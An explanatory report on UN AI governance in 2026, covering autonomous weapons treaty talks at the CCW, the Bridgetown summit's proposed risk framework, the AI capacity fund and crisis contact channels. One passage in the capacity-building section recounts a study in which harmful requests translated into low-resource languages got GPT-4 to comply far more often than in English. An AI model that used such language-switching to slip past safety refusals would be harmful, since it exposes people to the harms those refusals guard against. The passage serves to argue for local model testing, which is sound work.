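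Some of the ITU's AI work is of the same kind, such as a 2019 architecture for running machine learning in mobile networks. Standards for safety or fairness are harder, because engineers cannot settle them by checking whether two devices connect. At the July Dialogue, Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian IT company, said his team had trouble using an AI model to match the requirements of different rulebooks, because even basic words like "transparency" had different meanings, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. He said that transparency in a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) means that people can explain how a model works, while in the EU AI Act it means that a company can produce evidence such as system logs. A company could therefore satisfy one text and fail the other. There is little evidence so far that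 governments have written the ITU's AI standards into law, probably partly because of differences like this one.

### Autonomous weapons: twelve years of treaty talks

Treaties usually take years to negotiate. The main test of using them to govern AI is autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites a UN definition of these as weapons that identify, select and attack targets without human intervention.

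States discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework to which they can add protocols on particular weapons. It has 128 parties and five protocols, the latest from 2003. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. A party can even block a protocol that it would not have to join, since protocols bind only the states that accept them.

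The parties held informal expert meetings from 2014 and set up a Group of Governmental Experts at their review conference in 2016. In 2019 they endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles. At the next review conference, in 2021, they failed to agree on negotiations. In November 2023, according to a document from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, they told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The experts were to draft the contents of an agreement while leaving open whether it would be a treaty.

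By then many governments had lost patience and turned to the General Assembly, which decides by vote and includes more than 60 states that do not belong to the CCW. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, and a year later, in resolution 79/62, it arranged consultations in New York for May 2025. Supporters used the Assembly mainly to press the CCW, and did not start treaty negotiations there. *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing by Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, published on the Dutch government site Netherlands and You, lists some of that pressure. Governments had asked his group, in both its mandate and the Pact for the Future, to finish before the end of 2025 if possible.

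The group finished on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Its report covers five matters, as In den Bosch told a preparatory meeting that month, in the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*:

- a description of what counts as a lethal autonomous weapons system
- confirmation that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to such systems
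- a requirement of human judgement and control
- measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life
- responsibility and accountability

Even here, consensus required concessions. Austria's representative said the outcome was well below expectations because a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and important paragraphs had disappeared. Russia's representative welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for any new restrictions, and wanted each state to decide for itself how humans control its weapons. He also called discussion in other forums counterproductive.

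Support for negotiations grew nonetheless. In September 2025, 42 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft. A year later the number was over 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On 29 October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's disarmament committee voted for a resolution calling on the CCW to move to negotiations on an "instrument" (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, and nine states abstained. The word "instrument" was convenient because it can mean a treaty or a set of guidelines. Midway through the review conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding text, though JURIST described some of these as only open to negotiating one.

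### What happened to the word "negotiate"

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, had proposed 15 days of negotiation in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. A clear majority backed this proposal early in the week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the wording changed as delegates tried to win over the two countries.

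| Date | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday 19 November, evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday 20 November, afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
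| Saturday 21 November, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia's delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Løvold, who supports a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States. The United States did push for voluntary norms throughout, but in his account of the last hours, the recorded objections to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions" came from Russia.

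The expert group has until the end of 2028 to draft the instrument, and the parties will then decide whether to make it legally binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended this as a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate for a binding text. The new mandate is a small advance, because the group previously had to formulate only elements of an instrument and must now write the instrument itself. But Russia or the United States can block a protocol in 2028, as they did in 2026.

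Defenders of consensus argue that weapons rules are most valuable when the states that have the weapons accept them. The United Kingdom's representative wanted any new mandate to preserve the agreement reached in September, and China's also asked for a mandate acceptable to all. The argument is reasonable if the holdouts may eventually agree, but that looks unlikely on the present timetable, given that twelve years have passed and Russia rejects any new restriction in principle.

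Supporters of a treaty could take it to another forum, as governments have done before. Governments negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions outside the UN after the CCW had produced weaker results or none. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, but the General Assembly adopted it by vote within days. The October vote suggests that a majority may support a similar step on autonomous weapons, although some of the 163 states in favour would probably drop out if the text were binding.

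A treaty without the main military powers can still have some influence. The United States never joined the mine ban, but stayed close to its terms for many years before it sent mines to Ukraine in 2024. Autonomous weapons would be harder to police than mines, because inspectors can recognise a mine but may be unable to tell a drone that waits for human approval from one that does not. A software update can also turn one into the other.

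### The Bridgetown summit and its proposed framework

Two days after the Geneva conference ended, Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety. The UN expected about 150 participants, in person and online, including ministers, company leaders, heads of national AI safety institutes and members of the Panel. The United States was to send a senior diplomat, and organisers expected Chinese experts, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

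The organisers planned no negotiated outcome and left military uses of AI out of the discussions. Guterres still brought up autonomous weapons in conversation with Mottley, repeating that states should ban them and calling the idea of a machine choosing whom to kill "absolutely unacceptable".

Participants issued a Bridgetown Call to Action, which is mainly about investment in poorer countries' AI capacity. Separately, Guterres asked member states to begin discussing an AI Risk Management Framework, which has no connection with the US document of the same name. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists six elements:

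1. shared safety measures
2. common approaches to testing
3. clear safeguards and standards
4. basic transparency requirements
5. independent evaluation and oversight of advanced AI models
6. support so that every country can put the other elements into practice

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, had described the proposal three days earlier: "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". Countries would use it to build their own safety institutions. He said many of them cannot test a foreign company's model or prepare for an incident such as a cyber attack.

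This modest description fits five of the elements well. A government can adopt a testing method or a transparency rule without permission. The description fits independent oversight of advanced models less well, because evaluators need access to the models. For the most capable models, they need the cooperation of a few companies, or of governments that can compel those companies. Under a voluntary framework, companies could choose which evaluators to admit and what to show them. The Panel criticised the present system for much the same reason.

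Mottley favoured a more direct remedy. Asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency, she said this must be "a condition of the sale". A contract can include such a clause without a UN agreement. The switch would help if a model that Barbadian hospitals or ministries rely on malfunctioned. It would do much less against a criminal abroad who used the same model to attack a Barbadian bank, because the criminal would not be using Barbados's access to the model.

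### From a proposal to something countries apply

The framework would have to pass through several stages before it affected a company or a user.

1. **Governments agree on a text.** The consultations among governments for the May 2027 Dialogue are the most obvious place to start. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push.

2. **The General Assembly endorses it.** Guterres's one-year deadline runs out in November 2027, during the session in which the Assembly will review the Global Digital Compact. A resolution adopted over American objections would carry less weight with American companies.

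3. **Specialists turn the headings into procedures.** "Common approaches to testing" has little effect until someone specifies which dangerous abilities to test for, with which methods and in which languages. National AI safety institutes and standards bodies would do most of this work.

4. **Governments adopt the procedures at home.** They can put them into laws, licences or procurement contracts. A ministry could, for example, refuse to buy a model without a test report in the agreed format.

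5. **Someone checks the results.** A regulator needs staff who can read a test report, and some way to penalise a false one.

Diplomats could finish the political stages in a year if the text stayed general. The technical work would take longer. Experience at the July Dialogue suggests that agreement on principles can hide differences in practice. Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, said that Japan and partners in ASEAN had compared their frameworks for advanced AI and found far more similarities than gaps. Ahmed's team found the real disagreements in the individual controls that an auditor has to check.

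At the same session, Costa Rica proposed a smaller package called "minimal viable interoperability". Before the 2027 Dialogue, governments would work on shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and ways to evaluate models in many languages. They could later recognise one another's tests and certificates. This would be a sensible first version of the framework, because it needs no new institution and would still be useful if the larger negotiation stalled.

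### Whether non-binding texts change anything

Sceptics say voluntary texts let governments look active while companies and armies carry on as before. The talks on autonomous weapons support this view. The CCW's parties endorsed guiding principles for these weapons in 2019, but in July 2026 Johnson's UN News report, *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, described them as already the norm on the battlefield. That is probably too strong, but the principles clearly did not hold back the weapons' development.

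Japan's experience, however, is decent evidence that a voluntary text can shape what a law contains. Iida told the Dialogue that Japan had based its domestic guidelines and its national AI law on the OECD's AI principles, which are no more binding than a UN resolution. This is an official's account of his own government's motives. The case is weaker evidence that such a text can persuade a government to regulate strictly, because the Japanese law, passed in 2025, imposes no penalties on companies.

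A General Assembly resolution can be effective when it sets a clear rule and a deadline, and a country with a large market can penalize those who ignore it. In an older example, from 1991, the Assembly called for an end to large-scale driftnet fishing on the high seas by the end of 1992. The resolution was not binding, but Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which ran the main fleets, agreed to stop. The United States gave them good reason to by passing a law that allowed it to ban fish imports from countries that continued.

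President Emmanuel Macron of France suggested something similar for AI in a video message to the Bridgetown summit, arguing that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call to gain access to markets. The size of the market matters a great deal, because a company could stop selling in Barbados, which has fewer than 300,000 people, more easily than it could leave the European Union or India.

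Binding texts do not guarantee lasting restraint either. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the mine ban treaty because of the threat from Russia, as the treaty allows. As the Panel noted, there is little evidence on how well either binding or non-binding texts work for AI. A UN framework would most likely help governments that want rules but lack the staff to write them. It would probably do little to restrain the leading developers unless the United States, China or a very large market made compliance a condition of doing business.

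### The red lines deadline

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* during the General Assembly's high-level week. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on clear and verifiable limits for AI, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", to prevent risks that no country could accept. The dangers they named included engineered pandemics, mass manipulation and the loss of human control. Ressa, who announced the call, and Bengio, who signed it, joined the Panel a few months later.

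As of 5 December 2026, governments have not reached such an agreement, and no negotiation under way could produce one this year. In Bridgetown, Guterres was still asking them to begin discussions. The closest thing to progress is a set of declarations, including a call for control of frontier models that was led by Norway and Finland and signed by 32 states and the European Commission. None of the declarations includes the enforcement that the signatories of the red lines call wanted. Governments also missed the 2026 deadline that Guterres and the ICRC had set for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

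The deadline for the red lines was very ambitious. A workable red line needs precise wording, a way to detect violations and a penalty. Scientists do not yet have reliable tests for loss of control, probably the most serious danger on the list, so negotiators would struggle even to word a red line for it.

Narrower limits are more likely to succeed. At the July Dialogue, Guterres asked countries to adopt an AI Child Safety Pledge. Under the pledge, companies would need child-specific safety tests and independent oversight before releasing a system that children can use, and would not allow their AI to generate sexual images of children. If a child showed signs of distress, the system would have to stop and connect the child to a person. Sexual images of children are already a crime in many countries, so police and courts there could enforce that part of the pledge without a new treaty.

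## How does the UN help countries build AI capacity, and who pays?

The last element of Guterres's proposed risk framework is support for countries that could not apply the rest of it alone. The UN already offers some support, mostly training, advice and assessments of how ready a country is for AI. UN agencies, donor governments, foundations and companies pay for this through many separate arrangements. Guterres wants a dedicated fund of $3 billion, but no pledges to it were publicly known as of early December 2026.

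### The size of the gap

Computing power is the most unevenly distributed part of AI capacity. The Panel found that only 10% of the computing capacity in the largest known AI clusters is outside the United States and China. Many people cannot even use AI that others have built, because they are not online. Guterres said in July 2026 that about a third of humanity was still offline, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*.

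Skills are harder to count, but one rough indicator is whether a government has a national AI strategy. In 2024, 59% of UN member states had none, as did 84% of the least developed countries, according to the UN Secretary-General's report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). Having a strategy is weak evidence of skills, since many governments that have one lack a plan for carrying it out, but governments without one often haven't decided which ministry is in charge of AI.

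The gap is also wide in emergency response. High-income countries have 500 incident response teams, which deal with cyber attacks and similar failures, while low-income countries have six. Global Issues reported that Gill, the UN's technology envoy, took these figures from the World Bank's World Development Report 2026. The World Bank classes nearly 90 economies as high-income and about 25 as low-income, so there are on average more than five teams per high-income country and about one for every four low-income countries. The count does not measure the quality of the teams.

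The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* explains that many languages spoken in low- and middle-income countries have little text online, which limits how well AI systems can serve the people who speak them.

### Why a country that builds no models still has to test them

Developers test their models most thoroughly in English and a few other widely used languages. Good results in those languages do not guarantee accuracy or safety in others. Users can get around a model's safety protections more easily in some languages with little digital text, according to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary of the Panel's latest work on a UN staff network's site. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. By trying several languages, they got GPT-4 to comply with 79% of the requests,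 compared with less than 1% in English. Developers have improved their models since then, but the Panel's finding suggests that the problem persists.

AI can also enter a country without any decision by its government. Robert Opp, the chief digital officer of the UN Development Programme (UNDP), told the July Dialogue that AI was arriving through procurement and vendors too fast for institutions to keep up, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Bridging AI divides* (2026). For example, a hospital may renew a software contract and find that the new version uses AI to summarise patients' records.

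A basic local test is fairly simple. Native speakers write questions based on real use, such as how to treat a crop disease or who qualifies for a benefit, along with correct answers. Testers ask the model the questions in the local language and in English, and compare the scores. They also add harmful requests to see whether the model refuses them in both languages. A ministry can use the results to choose between suppliers or to demand fixes before it signs a contract.

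Some tests are too difficult for most small countries to run. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, takes rare expertise and, ideally, access that only the developer can give. For these dangers, it makes more sense to rely on a few well-equipped institutes, provided other countries can see and trust the results.

### Resolution 78/311 and the network of centres

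General Assembly resolution 78/311 on AI capacity-building, which China sponsored in 2024, encourages richer countries to help poorer ones with training, infrastructure and technology. It also calls for a non-discriminatory business environment for AI, which many observers read as a criticism of American limits on chip exports to China. The resolution has no budget and created no programme. Its main results are diplomatic: the group of friends that China and Zambia lead, and a Chinese action plan that promised ten training programmes for developing countries by the end of 2025.

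The network of training centres that the UN's advisory body recommended opened in Geneva on 5 July 2026 as the Global Network of Centres for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building. Saudi Arabia and Kenya started the work on it, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026). Its members are mostly universities, research centres and civil society organisations from more than 20 countries, according to HIIG (2026), a Berlin research institute and the first German member. After five months there is little to evaluate. One likely weakness is that centres with generous government funding will be able to offer far more courses than the rest.

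Governments disagree about how much more the UN should do. In December 2025 the General Assembly asked the UN's working group on AI to map existing programmes, fill the gaps and set up a fellowship for government officials. Some members worried about duplication, according to CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*. Global Partners Digital (2025), a digital rights group, reports that the G77 wanted stronger commitments on capacity-building and technology transfer, but the EU and others preferred to work through existing processes and largely prevailed. The Assembly also invited the ITU to set up a task force on financing digital development, which is due to report in 2027.

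### Readiness assessments and training

UNESCO's Director-General, Khaled El-Enany, told the Dialogue that about 80 countries had finished UNESCO's readiness assessment or were working on it by July 2026. Each assessment ends with policy recommendations.

El Salvador published its assessment on 18 June 2026. Vice-President Félix Ulloa said the country had scored well on legislation and poorly on the gap between towns and the countryside. The government had given schools more than 1.2 million laptops and tablets, but in mountainous areas without a connection, pupils used them to play solitaire. Officials had already seen this problem when they introduced the devices, so the assessment mostly confirmed what they knew. It may still help them argue for money, and a country with less experience would probably learn more from such an assessment.

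According to El-Enany, UNESCO has also provided training and tools for more than 50,000 civil servants and judicial staff in 192 countries. That is an average of about 260 people per country, and the count doesn't measure what they learned. A smaller UNESCO programme looks more likely to build lasting skills. Officials from Africa and small island states work with a mentor for six months to apply the readiness assessment and a related ethics tool to a real problem in their own government, according to an ITU page. The ITU's AI Skills Coalition, which has 50 partners, offers courses to the general public.

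In September 2026 the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies launched a Blueprint for National AI Strategies, an interactive tool that guides governments from a first mandate to a costed strategy. Lesotho is the first country to use it, starting with how to get computing power when energy and water are scarce, according to the office's *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026* (2026).

Good evaluations of AI capacity-building are rare. In his financing report, Guterres cited a German government course for policymakers and said that more than 87% of its graduates "have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". Most individual officials can't have implemented a national strategy themselves, so the figure presumably counts graduates who contributed to one in some way. A better evaluation would check whether ministries in countries that received help later bought better AI systems,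 or caught more faults in them, than ministries in similar countries that received none.

### The Panel's brief on routes to capacity

The Panel published its second thematic brief, on capacity-building, on 22 November 2026, the day before the Bridgetown summit. The brief describes three routes to AI capacity: using existing systems, running or adapting open models, and building new ones. The Panel advises governments to start from the problem they want to solve, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026).

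The economics support this advice. *Financing the AI Triad* (2026), a white paper from the University of Oxford, explains that the computing power needed for any given ability falls as methods improve, but the amount used to train the most advanced models keeps growing exponentially. A country with a modest budget therefore falls further behind if it tries to match those models, while last year's abilities become cheaper to reproduce. At the Dialogue, Gabon's digital minister, Marc-Alexandre Doumba, likewise said that poorer economies "can't even aspire" to do AI the way the largest ones do, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *AI opportunities and implications*.

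The Panel's members think that data and the rules for managing it have the highest reuse value but currently attract the least investment. A good collection of medical conversations in Wolof, for example, can help adapt one model this year and test another in five years, when today's chips will be nearly obsolete. The members add that countries can build decent language models at modest cost from open models, rented compute and carefully selected local data.

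They go too far in suggesting that countries can "sidestep many AI risks" in this way. A ministry that uses a small model to diagnose crop disease avoids some of the problems of a general chatbot, but criminals can still use frontier models to attack its payment systems.

### The proposed Global Fund

Guterres's 2025 financing report sorts countries into five tiers. Countries in tier 0, "AI nascent", have very little expertise and unreliable electricity and internet connections, and private investors see almost no prospect of a return there. Tier 1 countries usually have a strategy, some computing power in universities or ministries, and a few pilot projects. In tier 4, the highest, companies and researchers train their own large models.

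The Global Fund for AI would mainly help tier 0 countries reach tier 1. Each would get what Guterres calls a minimum irreducible capacity: basic skills, compute, data and models, along with a national strategy and links to international partners. He estimated that $1 billion to $3 billion could do this for a group of countries within two to four years. UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026) reported that he set a target of $3 billion in February 2026. The UN counts 92 states as vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked or small islands. An equal split of $3 billion among them would give each about $33 million, while $1 billion would give each about $11 million.

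His report offers several ways to raise and stretch the money:

- grants from governments and foundations, which would be the core of the fund
- voluntary donations by technology platforms of 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of their transactions
- similar contributions from cryptocurrency exchanges
- loans from development banks alongside the fund's grants
- bonds that investors buy now and donor governments repay over many years
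- debt relief for countries that spend the savings on AI capacity

Most of the unusual funding options look weaker when examined closely. A 0.05% donation from the platforms would raise $1 billion a year only if it applied to $2 trillion of transactions. Guterres's precedent is a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006, or roughly $130 million a year, for Unitaid, a global health body. Governments made passengers pay that charge, whereas technology companies could stop donating at any time. Bonds make money available sooner but don't increase the total, because donors still have to pay eventually. They suit vaccines, which protect a child for decades, better than chips, which need replacing after about five years.

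The fund's main model is the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002 and ties payments to results. It is a good model for spending money, but raising money has become much harder. Governments cut international health funding in 2025 at an unprecedented scale and speed, according to The Global Fund's *Progress Against the World’s Deadliest Infectious Diseases Is on a Knife-Edge* (2026). An AI fund would ask many of the same donors for money, and a finance minister may find it hard to justify paying for GPUs while cutting funding for malaria treatment.

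Guterres has pointed out that $3 billion is less than 1% of the annual revenue of a single technology company, which is true only of the few companies with revenues above $300 billion. The comparison shows that those companies could afford the fund, but it does not show why they should pay for it. The UN's official tracker lists only one milestone for the Global Digital Compact's commitment on AI financing, the submission of Guterres's report, and marks it as completed (United Nations, *Objective 5.9*). In July 2026 Guterres said he would soon present recommendations for the fund, and in Bridgetown in November he was still describing it as a proposal.

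Larger sums have been announced elsewhere. Participants at a 2025 summit on AI in Africa resolved to create a $60 billion fund for the continent. Guterres warns in his report that several such announcements had no clear source of money. Even if the fund reached all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states in other regions might still get nothing.

### The cost of a small testing facility

Testing is one of the cheaper things the fund could pay for. Guterres's report gives no unit prices, so the following budget is illustrative. It is for a small regional facility with 16 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. The hardware price is typical of the 2025 market, and the other figures are round assumptions.

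| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs | $350,000 each | $700,000 once |
| Storage, networking and installation | Lump sum | $300,000 once |
| Staff | 12 people at $80,000, including overheads | $960,000 a year |
| Test sets by native speakers | Several languages | $300,000 a year |
| Premises, security and maintenance | Lump sum | $300,000 a year |
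| Fees for using commercial models | Lump sum | $200,000 a year |
| Electricity | 30 kilowatts, with cooling, at $0.30 per kilowatt-hour | $80,000 a year |

Each facility would cost $1 million up front and about $1.8 million a year, or $8.4 million over four years. Ten would cost $84 million, less than 3% of a $3 billion fund or about 8% of a $1 billion one. Staff account for nearly half the cost and hardware for an eighth. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, especially if the facilities had to compete with technology companies for engineers, but the fund could still afford them.

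The two servers together have 1,280 gigabytes of GPU memory. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes if each parameter takes one byte. The facility could therefore run very large open models, though only for a few users at a time. It would test closed models over the internet, as a paying customer. It could not do the work of the UK's AI safety institute, which began with £100 million and has had early access to unreleased models.

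Renting GPUs might be cheaper than buying them. At $3 per GPU-hour, a plausible price in 2025, renting 16 GPUs around the clock would cost about $420,000 a year. Owning them would cost about $330,000 a year, counting electricity and spreading the purchase over four years. Buying is therefore cheaper only if the GPUs are busy more than about three-quarters of the time, and one small country's testers would rarely keep them that busy.

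### Regional pools of GPUs

GPUs are more likely to be heavily used when countries share them. Participants in Bridgetown proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies work together to give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of GPUs, Xinhua reported. The proposal has no announced size, host or budget yet.

In a pool, several countries could pay jointly for a cluster or a block of rented capacity, and one of them would provide the building and a reliable power supply. Universities, start-ups and ministries would then apply to a committee for hours of computing time. European countries already share supercomputers in this way through a joint body called EuroHPC.

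The hard parts of sharing computing capacity are mostly political. Members must agree where to put the machines, who goes first when demand is high, and whether one country's health records may cross a border for processing. The host could also cut off the others in a dispute. Renting from a commercial provider avoids the argument about location but leaves the pool dependent on that provider. A sensible start would be to rent capacity for a year or two, measure how much members use, and buy machines only if demand is high.

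### Does foreign AI make countries more dependent?

Critics fear that capacity-building programmes will train people to use foreign products and leave their countries dependent on them. UNCTAD (2025), the UN's trade and development agency, warns that smaller countries may lack the institutions and economic strength to regulate the large companies that lead AI. In El Salvador, for example, schools run on Google Classroom, and pupils have personal AI tutors that President Nayib Bukele obtained for free in an agreement with Elon Musk. A free service can become expensive once teachers rely on it, and El Salvador has little power to object if the supplier changes the terms or the model.

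Estonia's experience is a partial answer. President Alar Karis told the Dialogue that his country was too small to build its own AI platform for schools, so it worked with OpenAI and Google. The companies made a version that discusses questions with pupils instead of just giving them answers. Estonia also offered teachers training before expanding the programme. It still depends on foreign companies, but it knew what it wanted and had enough expertise to ask for it. EU law also strengthens its position, an advantage El Salvador lacks.

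The Panel proposes adapting open models to local needs. This removes one danger, since a company cannot withdraw a model that a government has already downloaded. But most leading open models come from China or the United States, and renting compute makes countries partly dependent again. Full independence is unrealistic for most countries, but they can keep their own data, train their own testers and avoid contracts that make it hard to change supplier. These steps would protect them from the worst forms of dependence at a modest cost.

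### Do donors use capacity-building to gain influence?

Countries that help others build AI capacity very likely do so at least partly to serve their own interests. China, which sponsored resolution 78/311, has publicly backed the new network of centres. Its deputy representative in Geneva, Shen Jian, called the network an important milestone for inclusive AI development across the Global South, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026). The United States is open about its commercial aims. In July 2025 President Trump ordered officials to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from chips to applications. An official who learns AI regulation from one country's experts is more likely to copy that country's rules and buy from its companies.

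Companies have similar interests. The programme for the launch of Lesotho's blueprint listed a marketing executive from G42, an Emirati AI company, as a panellist and a Microsoft data centre manager as moderator. Both companies sell the kind of infrastructure Lesotho is trying to obtain. This doesn't show that either influenced the strategy, but the UN should keep potential suppliers out of the drafting.

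Defenders reply that poor countries would face the same pressures without the UN, and would have to negotiate alone with each donor. A pooled fund weakens the link between a donor and a particular recipient. Guterres's report also proposes that countries request the help they want, that independent experts assess projects, and that the fund publish its contributions and decisions. These are good safeguards, but donors would sit on the steering committee, and a voluntary fund cannot easily refuse its largest contributor.

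The health fund that Guterres uses as a model handles this better than his outline does. Its board gives ten votes to donors and ten to the countries and communities that carry out the programmes. In his report, Guterres calls for "balanced representation" but does not specify how votes would be divided. It would be better to agree on equal voting before any large donor pays in, because the donor would have more power to refuse it afterwards.

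## Which channels exist for an international AI crisis?

No worldwide channel built for AI emergencies is operating yet. A government that wanted to warn others about a dangerous AI system could look up their officials in a UN directory for cyber incidents, ask the Security Council to meet, or call someone it already knows. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but neither has said publicly how it will work.

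### The UN's directory of contacts

In the Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory, each participating state names officials whom other states can contact about serious incidents in information and communications technology (ICT), the UN's term for computers and networks. Some are diplomats and others are technical staff, who often work in the national team that responds to cyber attacks, according to interface's *The new United Nations mechanism on cybersecurity*. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, runs the directory's online portal.

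Government experts proposed the directory in 2015, but states did not establish it until 2022. The United States and China were among those that hesitated, according to Dominioni's *Confidence-building measures* (2026). A few governments worried about cost, sovereignty and overlap with regional directories. When the portal opened on 9 May 2024, 92 states had named contacts, according to Digital Watch's *Global POC directory established by OEWG on ICT security* (2024). The number later passed 100, according to *Global intergovernmental points of contact directory* by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. That left up to 92 of the UN's 193 members unlisted. UNIDIR suggests that these states may not know about the directory or may lack suitable staff. They probably also have the fewest other ways to get help.

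If a response team in Ghana traced an attack on Ghanaian hospitals to servers in another country, a Ghanaian official would look up that country's contact and write or call without going through UN staff. The official would also decide what to put in the message, because states have not agreed on a standard template. UNODA circulated an example in March 2025, and Dominioni lists the template among the matters still open. Without an agreed template, the message may leave out technical details that the other side needs to act.

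The recipient has no legal duty to do anything. In 2021, government experts agreed, in guidance on applying the UN's voluntary 2015 norms, that a state receiving such a notice should acknowledge it and make reasonable efforts to help. They added that acknowledging a notice does not mean agreeing with it. This is useful because officials may otherwise fear that any reply will look like an admission of guilt.

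UNODA checks the contacts with a "ping" test, an email that asks them to confirm receipt within 24 hours. It sent the first in June 2024. The tests are needed because contact details go out of date, as UNIDIR (2023) found in similar directories. In March 2025 UNODA, UNIDIR and the ITU also ran a simulation exercise, and governments have since called for regular tests and exercises. A reply to a ping shows that somebody reads the inbox, but not that this person could understand a report about an AI model or reach a minister at night. The 24-hour limit is also long, given that an AI agent can break into a network in minutes.

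The directory would suit AI crises that are also ICT incidents, such as an AI-driven attack on a power grid or the theft of a model from a company's servers. But if a model helped someone make a biological weapon, a cyber response team would be the wrong office to call. States, again including China and the United States, were also cautious about listing contacts in private companies, so a government cannot use the directory to find the engineer who could switch a model off.

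### The Global Mechanism and its disputes over procedure

Since 2026 the Global Mechanism has overseen the directory. States have discussed ICT security at the UN since 1998, and the Mechanism is the UN's first permanent forum on the subject. It replaced a working group that finished in July 2025. It runs in five-year cycles, each with two two-year phases followed by a review conference, according to Global Partners Digital's *First Organisational Session of the Global Mechanism on ICTs* (2026). Every year it holds one week of plenary meetings and one week of meetings in two thematic groups, one on specific threats to peace and security and the other on capacity-building. It makes all decisions by consensus.

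Governments spent much of the first year arguing about procedure. At the organisational session in March, they elected Egriselda López of El Salvador, who also co-chaired the July Dialogue, to lead the forum for two years. Russia objected to how she was nominated. Iran and Russia then disputed the wording of one agenda item, and the session ended without an agenda, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*.

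López settled the agenda by July. Governments adopted a compromise covering both 2026 and 2027 at the opening of the plenary, which ran from 20 to 24 July in New York, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). They should therefore not have to repeat this argument next year, but three other disputes continued.

- **Who leads the thematic groups.** López appointed the co-facilitators herself after consulting governments. Germany, Brazil and South Korea welcomed this. China's representative objected that nobody had ever appointed facilitators in the UN's cyber talks without consensus.
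- **What the groups discuss.** South Korea proposed ransomware and the protection of critical infrastructure, and Germany noted wide support for both. Brazil's suggestions included further work on the directory. China's representative said that picking whichever topics had the most support would turn consensus into a kind of voting.
- **Who else may attend.** Eight states objected to some of the outside organisations that had applied to attend plenary meetings. López spoke to all eight, and none withdrew its objections. In a joint statement published by Global Partners Digital (2026), civil society groups called the number of objections "unprecedented".

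China reasonably argues that the founding text leaves the first group's mandate broad because governments could not agree on a narrower one. But if every choice of topic needs unanimity, any one state can prevent the group from starting work. Kiribati's representative said that small states most wanted to avoid losing the months before December to procedure, according to the United Nations transcript of the second meeting.

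Some of the proposals would help in a crisis. Russia wants legally binding agreements, which most Western governments oppose. It also called for improvements to the directory and for cyber exercises under UN auspices, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) by the Russian association NAIIS. Of the three, the exercises should be the easiest to accept, since governments have already endorsed simulations for the directory.

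The thematic groups meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026. They could usefully draft a message template with a few fields for AI: which model is involved, who runs it, whether it is still active and whether the developer knows. However, the groups can only make recommendations, and the plenary next meets in 2027. The Global Mechanism can improve the tools that states use in an emergency, but it has only two regular weeks of meetings a year, so it is not suited to handling one.

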